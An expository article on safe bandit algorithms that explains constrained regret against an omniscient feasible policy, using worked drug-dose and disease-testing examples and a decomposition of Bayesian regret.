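# Constrained regret in safe bandits: comparing a learner with a policy that knows the hidden parameters

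## Bandits with a hidden constraint

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker, called the learner, repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward after each pick. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible without knowing beforehand which option gives the most. In a safe bandit, each pick also has a cost, and the learner must keep the cost below a limit while discovering the costs by trial. Safe bandits model drug trials, recommendation systems and the management of power grids.

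Researchers usually score a learner by its constrained regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Finding that policy requires the true rewards and costs, which the learner never sees. Constrained regret therefore includes both losses from the learner's mistakes and losses that no learner could have avoided without this information.

### The bandit problem

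The name "bandit" comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the literature goes back to a 1933 article by Thompson, and the original application was the design of medical trials that yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

In the basic model, the learner chooses one of K actions, also called arms, in each of T rounds, where T is the horizon. Each action has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know. When the learner picks an action, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 drawn from that action's distribution. The mean of the distribution is the action's expected reward, and the difference between a single draw and the mean is noise. For example, two patients on the same dose of the same drug can respond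 differently.

The learner sees only the reward of the action it picked. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment and finds out whether the patient gets better, but not how the same patient would have done on another treatment. With such limited feedback, a greedy learner, which tries each action once and then always takes the one with the best average so far, can settle on the wrong action. Suppose one action always gives a reward of ½, while a second gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. With probability ¼, the second action gives 0 on its only trial. The learner then takes the first action forever and loses ¼ in expected reward every round. To avoid this, it has to explore, which means using some rounds to check whether actions that look inferior really are.

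A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a round. The learner's policy may change as data come in, and it may be random: a doctor may toss a coin between two treatments. The usual measure of how well the learner's policies do over the whole horizon is regret. Write r(a) for the expected reward of action a, and a_t for the action played in round t. Then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\cdot\max_a r(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a_t)\,].$$

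The first term is the expected reward of someone who knows the best action and plays it in every round, and the second is the learner's expected reward. The difference between them is ordinary, unconstrained regret. Subtracting the learner's reward from a benchmark makes scores more comparable across problems, since some problems offer higher rewards than others.

The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. The greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to T, so its average regret per round does not go to zero. A learner that first tries every action equally often and then commits to the one that looks best can reduce regret to about T^(2/3), and better exploration reduces it to about √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin show that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on this last rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For both exploring learners, regret divided by T goes to zero,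 so given enough rounds they do almost as well per round as someone who knew the best action from the start.

### A cost and a limit

A learner often has to limit a cost as well as seek a high reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a drug that relieves a symptom but should not have too many side effects. Another example is a company that sends notifications to bring users back to its app, but too many notifications make people opt out. After each choice, the company observes a noisy reward signal (engagement) and a noisy cost signal (opting out). It wants the reward to be as high as possible while the cost stays, on average, at or below a threshold τ. The company knows τ because it set the threshold, but it doesn't know the expected cost of any strategy it hasn't tried.

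The limit applies to each round separately, so a very cautious choice in one round cannot offset a reckless one in the next, whereas under an overall budget it could. This is clearly the right reading for a drug trial, because each round treats a different patient.

The constraint also limits only the expected cost, so it is weaker than it may sound. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, stress that a treatment can be safe in this sense and still harm some of the patients who receive it. They therefore use the term "pseudo-constraints".

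The limit τ on expected cost can apply to each action or to the policy as a whole. In the first version, every action the learner plays must have an expected cost of at most τ. In the second, which Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) study in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, the policy's expected cost must be at most τ, averaged over both the random choice of action and the noise. A policy that meets this constraint is feasible. It may give some probability to an action whose own expected cost is above τ, provided that lower-cost actions make up for it. The 2024 paper treats both versions, and relaxes the first because it often leads to overly conservative strategies. Whether the relaxation is acceptable depends on the application. A patient who is assigned a high dose receives all of it, even if the average over draws is within the limit. This objection is much weaker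 for app notifications.

The limit holds from the first round, when the learner has no data. The standard assumption is therefore that the learner knows a safe action from the start, meaning one with a cost below τ. Without such an action, the learner could not be sure of respecting the limit. The company's current practice or the established treatment is a natural candidate.

Some safe bandits have no separate cost signal. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) is motivated by systems such as a power grid, whose operator sets prices to steer demand and must keep within the grid's physical limits at every step. In the paper's model, the same unknown quantities determine both the objective and the constraint, and the learner knows how, so it can work out what is safe from the objective alone. Most later work gives the learner a separate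 cost signal, as does the model below.

### The linear model and its confidence sets

With many actions it becomes hopeless to estimate each one separately. The linear bandit gets around this by describing each action as a list of d numbers, a vector x, and assuming that reward and cost are weighted sums of those numbers:

$$r_t = \langle x_t,\theta^*\rangle + \text{noise}, \qquad c_t = \langle x_t,\mu^*\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

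Here ⟨x, y⟩ stands for x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. The reward parameter $\theta^*$ and the cost parameter $\mu^*$ are fixed vectors hidden from the learner. In the drug trial of Chen and colleagues, x gives the doses of d drugs in a cocktail, ⟨x, $\theta^*$⟩ is how well the cocktail works, and ⟨x, $\mu^*$⟩ might be the drop it causes in a score of liver function. The noise comes from differences between patients. A trial of one cocktail now gives information about every other cocktail that shares any of its drugs.

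The learner has to infer $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ from the noisy signals, and it needs to know how far its estimates may be off. The plain bandit without vectors shows the idea. If the learner has tried an action n times, the average of the rewards lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

of the true mean, except with a probability of at most 2/T⁴. Slivkins calls this distance the confidence radius. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds it is about 0.43 after a hundred trials and still 0.14 after a thousand, and halving it always takes four times as many trials. The well-known UCB algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") turns these intervals into a way of exploring: it plays the action whose interval reaches highest. Such an action is either good, in which case little is lost, or poorly known, in which case playing it narrows the interval. UCB attains the √(KT) rate up to logarithmic factors.

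The learner's choices depend on what it has already seen, which complicates the statistics. In an example from Slivkins, an algorithm plays an action in rounds 1 and 2, plays it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never plays it again. If the action was played three times, the first two rewards must have been 0, so the three rewards are not an ordinary independent sample. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) solved this problem for the linear model in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, and much of the work on safe bandits uses their result.

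It works as follows. After t − 1 rounds the learner forms the matrix

$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top ,$$

which records how often, and how strongly, it has tried each direction in the space of actions; λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. From this matrix and the rewards it computes a least-squares estimate $\hat\theta_t$. The confidence set is

$$C_t^{\theta} = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top \Sigma_t\,(\theta-\hat\theta_t)} \le \beta_t\Big\}, \qquad \beta_t = S\sqrt{\lambda} + R\,\sqrt{d\,\Big[\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \log\Big(1+\tfrac{L^2}{\lambda}\,(t-1)\Big)\Big]} .$$

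R measures the size of the noise, L is the greatest length an action vector can have, and S is a known bound on the length of $\theta^*$. A confidence set contains the parameter values that the data so far have not ruled out, at a stated probability. Here, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true $\theta^*$ in all rounds at once. The set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrower in directions the learner has tried more often. The same construction, using costs instead of rewards, gives a set $C_t^{\mu}$ for the cost parameter.

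When the set for $\theta^*$ is wide, the learner is unsure which action is best but can find out by trying the candidates, whereas a wide set for $\mu^*$ leaves it unsure which actions it is allowed to try.

### A running example

Suppose a doctor treats a long series of patients and chooses one of two doses of a drug for each. The reward is 1 if the patient's symptom goes away and 0 if it does not. The cost is 1 if the patient suffers nausea and 0 otherwise. The expected reward and cost of a dose are then the probabilities of these two events at that dose.

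| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Known to be safe at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A (low dose) | 0.2 | 0.1 | yes |
| Action B (high dose) | 0.9 | 0.7 | no |

The threshold τ is 0.4, so in each round the doctor's policy must keep the patient's chance of nausea, calculated before the dose is chosen, at or below 0.4.

The example fits the linear model if A is the vector (1, 0) and B is the vector (0, 1). The hidden parameters are then $\theta^*$ = (0.2, 0.9) and $\mu^*$ = (0.1, 0.7). With these vectors, the doctor learns nothing about B from giving patients A, even after a thousand patients. In a problem with intermediate doses and a linear response, the doctor would learn something about more distant actions by trying actions near the safe one.

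### Why ordinary regret is the wrong yardstick

The comparator in ordinary regret plays the action with the highest expected reward, which here means giving every patient the high dose and breaking the limit in every round. A doctor who keeps to the limit must choose A with some probability, so the doctor's expected reward is lower than the comparator's by at least a fixed amount per round. Obeying the limit therefore makes ordinary regret grow in proportion to T, however much the doctor has learned.

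This added regret also makes ordinary regret a poor way to tell learners apart. Regret that grows in proportion to T normally means a learner has failed, like the greedy one above, but under a binding limit an excellent safe learner's regret grows that way too. A doctor who prescribes B to everybody from the first day and never looks at the nausea figures has an ordinary regret of exactly zero.

The natural fix is constrained regret, which compares the learner with the best policy that stays within the limit. Identifying that policy requires knowing $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2023) therefore calls the comparator "omniscient" and warns against confusing it with the best policy available to an agent that sees only noisy rewards and costs.

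Ordinary regret also compares the learner with a policy that knows the hidden parameters. The comparison causes few problems there, because a learner without a limit can try every action as often as it needs and so approach that policy's performance. A hidden limit restricts how often the learner can try some actions. The doctor can find out how many patients B makes ill only by prescribing B, which may be unsafe.

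Noise can make a learner lose reward or break the constraint even when every action is equally informative about the constraint. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) gives a simple example with two possible worlds, in which an action is a number between 0 and 1. In one world the constraint allows every action and the best is 1; in the other it allows only 0. Every action gives the learner a noisy reading of the constraint, and the average reading differs between the worlds by the same amount for every action. The learner can therefore tell the worlds apart eventually, but it has to act while it is still unsure. Playing 0 in the first world loses reward, and playing 1 in the second breaks the constraint. The comparator knows which world it is in from the first round. This raises the question of what to compare the learner's reward with, since the comparator may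 know more than any learner could.

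## The omniscient feasible policy and how it is computed

A decision-maker who knows $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ can find the best policy within the limit without any learning, by solving an optimisation problem. In the linear model, this problem is usually easy. The solution is the omniscient feasible policy, the comparator in constrained regret. How much that policy earns depends a good deal on what the limit applies to.

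### The formal definition

Let $D_t$ be the set of actions on offer in round t. The set may change between rounds, for instance because patients differ in which drugs they can take. A policy π is then a probability distribution over $D_t$, and the feasible policies form the set

$$\Pi_t=\big\{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\langle x,\mu^*\rangle\le\tau\big\}.$$

Write $r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\langle x,\theta^*\rangle$ for the expected reward of a policy π. The omniscient feasible policy, "the oracle" for short, is the feasible policy for which this is highest:

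$$\pi_t^*\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\ r(\pi).$$

If the learner plays $\pi_t$ in round t, its constrained regret is

$$\text{Regret}_\tau(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,r(\pi_t^*)-r(\pi_t)\,\big].$$

This definition is from Afsharrad and colleagues. The policy $\pi_t^*$ depends on both hidden parameters, because $\mu^*$ determines which policies are feasible and $\theta^*$ determines which feasible policy is best. The formula does not include the best policy available to an agent that sees only noisy rewards and costs.

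The formula compares expectations, so chance outcomes don't affect the regret, which is why many papers call it "pseudo-regret". If the doctor chooses between the two doses by tossing a coin, the regret for that patient is the same whichever dose is chosen and whether or not the patient recovers. Afsharrad and colleagues also require every $\pi_t$ to be feasible, so no round's regret can be negative. Without this requirement, a learner could beat the oracle by breaking the limit, so some authors count only the positive part of each round's regret.

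An earlier comparator was a single action. Amani and colleagues, whose learner minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, measured regret against the action with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the constraint. In 2020 Pacchiano and colleagues replaced the single action with a distribution over actions and required the distribution's expected cost to stay within the limit. Afsharrad and colleagues build on that version.

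### From policies to mean actions

The definition asks for the best distribution over $D_t$, which may contain infinitely many actions. In the linear model the search is much smaller than it looks. Write z for the mean action of a policy, that is, the average of the action vectors weighted by their probabilities. Because reward and cost are both linear, the policy's expected reward is ⟨z, $\theta^*$⟩ and its expected cost is ⟨z, $\mu^*$⟩. Two policies with the same mean action therefore earn and cost the same, and the oracle only has to choose z:

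$$\max_z\ \langle z,\theta^*\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle z,\mu^*\rangle\le\tau,\quad z\in\text{conv}(D_t).$$

The last condition requires the vector to lie in the convex hull of the actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This rules out vectors that no mixture of actions can produce. In the running example, the hull is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the point (1 − p, p) stands for prescribing the high dose with probability p.

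The solution z* must still be converted into a policy, since the doctor cannot prescribe an average of two pills. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. Afsharrad and colleagues first find actions whose weighted average is z* in this way. They then run a small optimisation over the weights alone, which gives a policy that earns just as much and usually needs fewer actions.

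For an arbitrary set of actions, it can be hard to find actions that average to z*, and there appears to be no known efficient method that always works. The paper concentrates on sets made up of k convex pieces, such as several separate disks. Any point in the convex hull of such a set is a weighted average of k points, one from each piece, and a single convex program finds z* and these points together. Gaps between the pieces don't matter because the hull includes them. However, a learner that searches for the best action and the most favourable reward parameter at the same time can face an NP-hard problem.

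### Why m limits need at most m + 1 actions

When there is only one limit, each action can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Mixtures of two actions lie on the segment between their points, and mixtures of any number of actions fill the convex hull of all the points. The limit is a vertical line at τ, and the oracle is the highest point of the hull on or to the left of this line. If that point is a corner of the hull, the oracle plays a single action. Otherwise, the point is where the line crosses an upper edge, and the oracle mixes the two actions at the ends of that edge.

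With m limits, for example one on nausea and one on blood pressure, the argument runs through linear programming. Suppose the first step has produced actions $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The second step chooses their probabilities $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n\ge 0$:

$$\max_\beta\ \sum_i\beta_i\langle x_i,\theta^*\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\beta_i=1,\quad \sum_i\beta_i\langle x_i,\mu^{*(j)}\rangle\le\tau_j\ \ (j=1,\dots,m).$$

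Adding a variable for the unused part of each limit turns the m inequalities into equations, and the condition that the probabilities sum to one brings the total to m + 1. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than equations, so at most m + 1 actions receive positive probability. Each limit that is not fully used has a nonzero extra variable, which lowers this maximum by one. For example, a doctor with limits on nausea and blood pressure never needs to randomize among more than three treatments, even if a hundred are available.

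Pacchiano and colleagues stated the m + 1 result in 2020 for a finite list of actions, and Afsharrad and colleagues extended it to arbitrary action sets. It also makes the oracle easy to compute by hand. With one limit and a finite list, it's enough to check every single action that respects the limit and every pair with one action on each side of it. If a pair has costs $c_1\le\tau\le c_2$ (with $c_1<c_2$) and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the best mixture plays the costlier action with probability

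$$p=\frac{\tau-c_1}{c_2-c_1},$$

provided that it has the higher reward, and earns $r_1+p\,(r_2-r_1)$.

### The oracle in the running example

The low dose A has reward 0.2 and cost 0.1, the high dose B has reward 0.9 and cost 0.7, and τ is 0.4. The formula gives p = (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = ½. The oracle gives each patient A or B with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55.

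| What the limit applies to | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always B | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The policy as a whole | A and B with probability ½ each | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Each action | always A | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A doctor who prescribes A to everybody has a regret of 0.7 per patient against the first comparator, 0.35 against the second and zero against the third. Because regret depends on how the limit is interpreted, a regret figure means little unless the comparator is stated.

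In their 2020 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues expect the looser, policy-level limit to allow more reward. It does so by a wide margin in the example, but only because no dose between the two is available. If the set of actions is convex, every mean action is also an available action, so the best single safe action earns as much as the best mixture. Suppose the doctor could prescribe a medium dose, the vector (½, ½), and the response were linear. This dose would also give a reward of 0.55 at a cost of 0.4. It would arguably be better than the coin toss, because every patient would face a 0.4 chance of nausea, whereas the coin toss exposes half of them to a 0.7 chance. Amani and colleagues assume a convex set of actions, so in their setting the oracle earns the same reward under either version of the limit.

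The oracle can also change abruptly when a single hidden cost changes. In 2024 Pacchiano and colleagues constructed a pair of problems that differ only in this way. With concrete numbers filled in and τ = 0.4, the first four actions are:

| | Expected reward | Cost, first problem | Cost, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (known to be safe) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Action 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
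| Action 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Action 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the first problem, the oracle plays action 1 with probability ⅔ and action 2 with probability ⅓, earning about 0.53. In the second, action 4 has a low cost, so the oracle plays it with probability ⅔ in place of action 1 and earns about 0.73. The paper overlooks this mixture and gives action 4 alone, worth 0.6, as the optimum of the second problem. This understates the oracle's reward but does not invalidate the lower bound on regret that the paper uses the two problems to prove. The oracle knows which problem it faces, while a learner that has never tried action 4 cannot tell them apart.

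### The price of the constraint

A limit usually lowers even the oracle's reward, and the test problem in one simulation by Afsharrad and colleagues shows by how much. The actions are all points of the unit disk, with $\theta^*$ = (3, 2.5), $\mu^*$ = (0.5, 0.5) and τ = 0.5. The rewards are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Without the limit, the best action is about (0.77, 0.64), which points in the direction of $\theta^*$. Its reward is the length of $\theta^*$, √15.25 ≈ 3.9, but its cost of about 0.70 exceeds the limit. The limit requires the two coordinates of the action to sum to at most 1. When they sum to exactly 1, the reward is 2.5 + 0.5x₁, which grows with the first coordinate x₁. The point on this line with the largest x₁ still inside the disk is (1, 0), so this is the feasible optimum, with a reward of 3 and a cost of exactly 0.5. The oracle needs no mixture here because the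 disk is convex.

The difference of about 0.9 per round is the price of the constraint, and no part of it is constrained regret. A learner that played (1, 0) from the first round would have a constrained regret of zero, although over 2,000 rounds it would earn about 1,800 less than an unconstrained decision-maker. Write $v_\infty$ for the best expected reward per round without the limit and $v_\tau$ for the oracle's. If the set of actions stays the same, then

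$$\underbrace{T\,v_\infty-\sum_t r(\pi_t)}_{\text{ordinary regret}}\;=\;\underbrace{T\,(v_\infty-v_\tau)}_{\text{price of the constraint}}\;+\;\text{Regret}_\tau(T).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every learner.

In the running example, the constraint lowers the oracle's chance of relieving each patient's symptom by 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. Between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, each additional percentage point of permitted nausea raises this chance by 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 percentage points. At τ = 0.7, the oracle prescribes B to everyone and the constraint no longer lowers the chance of relief. Below τ = 0.1, no policy is feasible.

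Some cost thresholds don't reduce the oracle's reward. In a simulated problem of Pacchiano and colleagues, the best of four actions has a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2, so the oracle always plays it if the threshold is at least 0.2. If the threshold were 0.1, the oracle would have to play this action and the safe one, which has a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0, with probability 0.5 each, and would earn 0.4. A threshold that doesn't affect the oracle can still hamper a learner, which doesn't know at the start that the best action has a low cost.

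### What the oracle knows

The oracle knows the mean reward and mean cost of every action, the threshold, and the set of actions available in the current round. The learner also knows the threshold and the available actions, so its only disadvantage is not knowing the means.

The oracle is not fully omniscient, because it cannot predict the noise. In the running example, it has the information that B makes 70% of patients ill, but not which ones. A comparator that could predict each patient's reaction would give B to those who would recover without nausea, and would do better than 0.55. Neither a learner nor a doctor who knew the averages exactly could match it.

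The oracle also doesn't need past observations, because it already knows the means. It doesn't need to plan ahead either, because the limit applies to each round separately and the best policy for one patient does not depend on earlier or later patients. If the set of actions never changes, the oracle plays the same policy in all T rounds. With a single budget for the whole horizon, it might have to save some for rounds where using it brings more reward.

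### A limit on the realised cost

All the oracles so far satisfy a limit on the expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that this limit is too weak when an action affects the spread of outcomes as well as their average. They instead require the realised cost, the cost that actually occurs in the round, to be at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

In their model the learner sees a vector of patient features $X_t$ and chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The reward and cost are

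$$r_t=g(a)\,\big(\langle X_t,\theta^*\rangle+\text{noise}\big),\qquad c_t=g(a)\,\big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+\text{noise}\big),$$

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. A higher dose magnifies the noise together with the mean. If R measures the size of the cost noise, a dose meets the requirement whenever

$$g(a)\Big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau .$$

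The oracle never needs to randomise. It gives the largest dose that satisfies this inequality if the patient can expect to benefit, meaning that ⟨$X_t$, $\theta^*$⟩ is positive, and no treatment if the expected effect is negative.

Suppose a patient has ⟨$X_t$, $\theta^*$⟩ = 1 and ⟨$X_t$, $\mu^*$⟩ = 0.5, with τ = 0.4, R = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and g(a) = a, so that the expected reward equals the dose. An oracle that only has to limit the expected cost gives a dose of 0.8, but if the noise is symmetric, half of such patients then have a cost above 0.4. An oracle that has to limit the realised cost gives about 0.40. In a simulation by Dragazis and Pacchiano, an algorithm that controlled only the expected cost exceeded the threshold in between 13% and 24% of rounds, depending on τ.

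The paper describes its comparator as a clairvoyant policy that knows $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ and must satisfy the same realised-cost constraint as the learner. Strictly, the comparator satisfies a tighter constraint, because the inequality above has to work for every noise distribution of size R and is more cautious than necessary for most of them. If the noise in the example is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, a dose of 0.48 keeps the realised cost within the limit 95% of the time, while at 0.40 the risk of exceeding it is below 1%. An oracle that also knew the shape of the noise would earn 0.08 more per patient. This loss does not count as regret, because the learner and the comparator both bear it. Similarly, a stricter δ lowers the learner's reward without necessarily raising its regret, because the oracle's dose also falls, to 0.32 at δ = 0.001.

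The change is smaller for a cost that is either 0 or 1, like nausea in the running example. A realised cost of at most 0.4 then means no nausea, so the new requirement limits the chance of nausea to at most δ. This is the old limit on expected cost with δ in place of τ. With δ = 0.1 the doctor would have to prescribe A to everyone, and with any smaller δ no policy would be feasible.

### An oracle that decides whom to test

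The same idea applies to problems in which the decision isn't a treatment. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study a hospital that wants to find the carriers of a disease with as few tests as possible. For each arriving patient, the hospital sees a feature vector X, drawn from a distribution P. It can test the patient, which reveals whether they have the disease, or classify them as sick or healthy without a test and never learn whether it was right. The share of misclassified patients must stay at or below a limit τ. In this problem, tests replace lost reward and errors replace cost.

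The probability that a patient is sick is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where s = ⟨X, $\theta^*$⟩ is the patient's risk score. For an untested patient, the best guess is "sick" if s is positive and "healthy" if it is negative, and this guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|s|})$. The guess is close to a coin toss when the score is near zero, so someone who knows $\theta^*$ would test these patients and classify the others by their score. Such a rule is provably optimal if the limit on errors only has to hold on average. The proof relates the problem to the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the items that give the most value for their weight. Each untested patient saves one test but uses up some of the permitted errors, so the hospital should first skip testing the patients whose guesses are least likely to be wrong.

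The oracle tests everyone whose score lies between −h* and h*. The cut-off h* is the smallest h for which the expected share of errors is within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{|\langle X,\theta^*\rangle|>h\}}{1+e^{|\langle X,\theta^*\rangle|}}\right]\le\tau .$$

Let p* be the share of patients the oracle tests. Regret, called "safe regret" in the paper, is the expected number of tests the learner orders beyond p*T. Computing h* requires the patient distribution P as well as $\theta^*$, because the limit applies to an average over patients. The oracles in the earlier examples needed only the current round's actions.

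This oracle still tests most patients. Baharav and colleagues scale the features and $\theta^*$ so that all scores lie between −1 and 1, so even in the clearest cases a guess is wrong at least $1/(1+e)$ ≈ 27% of the time. With an error limit of 5%, the oracle can leave at most 0.05/0.27, or about 19%, of patients untested, so it tests at least 81%. A learner that tests everybody therefore orders at most 19 more tests per hundred patients than the oracle. Its regret still grows in proportion to T, but the small difference reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the learner.

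The learner also has to meet a stricter safety standard than the oracle. The oracle only has to keep its error rate within the limit in expectation, and in the paper's simulations the rate fluctuates around the limit and often exceeds it. The learner must keep its running error rate within the limit after every patient, with probability at least 1 − δ. A wrong guess about the first patient would make that rate 100%.

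Even a hospital that knew $\theta^*$ and P would incur part of the learner's regret if it had to meet the learner's safety standard. The paper gives a safety margin that would be enough for such a hospital. With a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, this margin uses up the whole limit for roughly the first 860 patients, so the hospital would have to test every one of them.

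## The best policy that can be learned from noisy feedback

A less demanding comparator than the oracle is the best policy that uses only what a learner could know about the hidden parameters, namely a prior over their values and the rewards and costs observed so far. This policy is usually much harder to compute than the oracle because it has to account for how each action affects what it can learn.

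### Three kinds of regret

A doctor who doesn't know how often the high dose causes nausea cannot pick a policy that is best in every case. Bayesian decision theory handles this uncertainty with a prior β, which gives a probability to each possible pair of hidden parameters w = (θ, μ) before any data come in. (This β is unrelated to the radius $\beta_t$ of a confidence set.) We call each pair a world, and the true world is ($\theta^*$, $\mu^*$). After every observation, the agent updates the probabilities of the worlds by Bayes' rule, and the result is its posterior.

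From here on, π is a plan for all T rounds that may use the data seen so far. Let U(π, w) be its expected total reward in world w, let U(π, β) be the average of U(π, w) over the prior β, and let U*(w) be the oracle's total reward in world w. The best learnable policy π*(β) is the one with the highest U(π, β). Many papers call it the Bayes-optimal policy.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, define three kinds of regret for a larger class of problems, in which actions can also change the state of the environment. For a bandit they are:

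| Name | Formula | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in world w | R(π, w) = U*(w) − U(π, w) | the oracle |
| Bayesian regret | L(π, β) = average of R(π, w) over β | the oracle |
| Bayes-optimal regret | R(π, β) = U(π*(β), β) − U(π, β) | the best learnable policy |

Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimal regret are easy to confuse. Bayesian regret compares the learner with the oracle and uses the prior only to average the result over worlds. Russo and Van Roy (2017) use the same definition in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* and note that it is also called "Bayes risk". Only Bayes-optimal regret compares the learner with a policy that also has to learn.

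### Splitting the regret in two

Bayesian regret is the oracle's average reward minus the learner's. Adding and subtracting the reward of the best learnable policy splits it:

$$L(\pi,\beta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\,U^*(w)-U(\pi^*(\beta),\beta)}_{\text{learning loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{U(\pi^*(\beta),\beta)-U(\pi,\beta)}_{\text{avoidable error}} .$$

A learner's Bayesian regret is the sum of a learning loss and an avoidable error, which Kleine Buening and colleagues write as L(π, β) = L(π*(β), β) + R(π, β). The learning loss is the Bayesian regret of the best learnable policy. The avoidable error is the learner's Bayes-optimal regret, and it is the only part that a better algorithm can reduce.

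Their paper has no cost limit, but the identity also holds with one. For any class of policies that count as safe, let π*(β) be the best policy in that class. The derivation adds and subtracts a single number, so it works for any class.

The limit affects whether each of the two parts can be negative. The avoidable error cannot be negative if the learner belongs to the safe class, but a learner that breaks the safety rule can beat the best safe policy and make this error negative. The learning loss cannot be negative if every policy in the class respects the true limit in every round, because the oracle is the best such policy in each world. Some safety rules allow breaches of the true limit, and under those rules a policy in the class can beat the oracle and make the learning loss negative.

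The split also depends on how strictly the class defines safety. If a hospital counted only "always prescribe A" as safe, a doctor who always prescribed A would have no avoidable error, and the whole shortfall would be learning loss. Learning loss can therefore be interpreted only alongside the safety rule.

### A high dose with two possible costs

The running example illustrates the size of the two parts. Suppose the doctor knows the rewards of both doses and the cost of the low dose A, but not the cost of the high dose B. B makes either 30% or 70% of patients ill, and the doctor considers the two rates equally likely. The threshold is still 0.4.

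| World | Cost of B | Oracle's share of B | Oracle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| High-cost | 0.7 | ½ | 0.55 |

Suppose also that each patient's chance of nausea must stay within the limit in both worlds. The high-cost world is the original example, so at first the doctor may prescribe B with a probability of at most ½. A doctor who uses ½ loses nothing in that world, because the oracle does the same. In the low-cost world the doctor earns 0.55 per patient, which is 0.35 less than the oracle's 0.9.

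This loss lasts until the doctor has enough evidence against the high-cost world, and only patients on B provide that evidence. Each one without nausea multiplies the odds in favour of the low-cost world by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each one with nausea divides them by the same factor. Both outcomes are possible in both worlds, so a doctor who insisted on certainty would stay at ½ forever. The requirement must therefore allow a small probability of error. Suppose that in the high-cost world the doctor may have at most a 1% chance of ever going above ½.

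One rule that meets this requirement is to keep giving B to half the patients until those on B without nausea outnumber those with nausea by six, and then to give everyone B. In the high-cost world, the probability that the lead ever reaches six is (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%. In the low-cost world, the lead grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per patient on B, so reaching six takes an average of 15 patients on B, or 30 patients in all. The average total loss is therefore 30 × 0.35 = 10.5.

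No safe doctor could do much better. In the low-cost world, each patient on B adds an average of 0.4 × ln(7/3) ≈ 0.34 to the log odds. By a standard bound for sequential tests, keeping the error probability at 1% takes at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 of this evidence on average, or about 14 patients on B. Since at most half of the patients may receive B, the switch takes at least 27 patients on average and adds about 9.5 to the regret. The first doctor's regret in this world is 10.5, so about 9.5 of it is learning loss and at most 1 is avoidable. If reward earned by breaking the limit is not counted, the regret in the high-cost world is zero, and averaging over the prior halves these regret figures.

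A second, timid doctor gives B to only a quarter of the patients until the lead reaches six. In the low-cost world, this doctor loses 0.525 per patient for 60 patients, or 31.5 in total. This is three times the first doctor's loss relative to the oracle. The ratio is much larger when both doctors are compared with the best learnable policy, because the timid doctor loses about 22 more than that policy and the first doctor loses at most 1 more.

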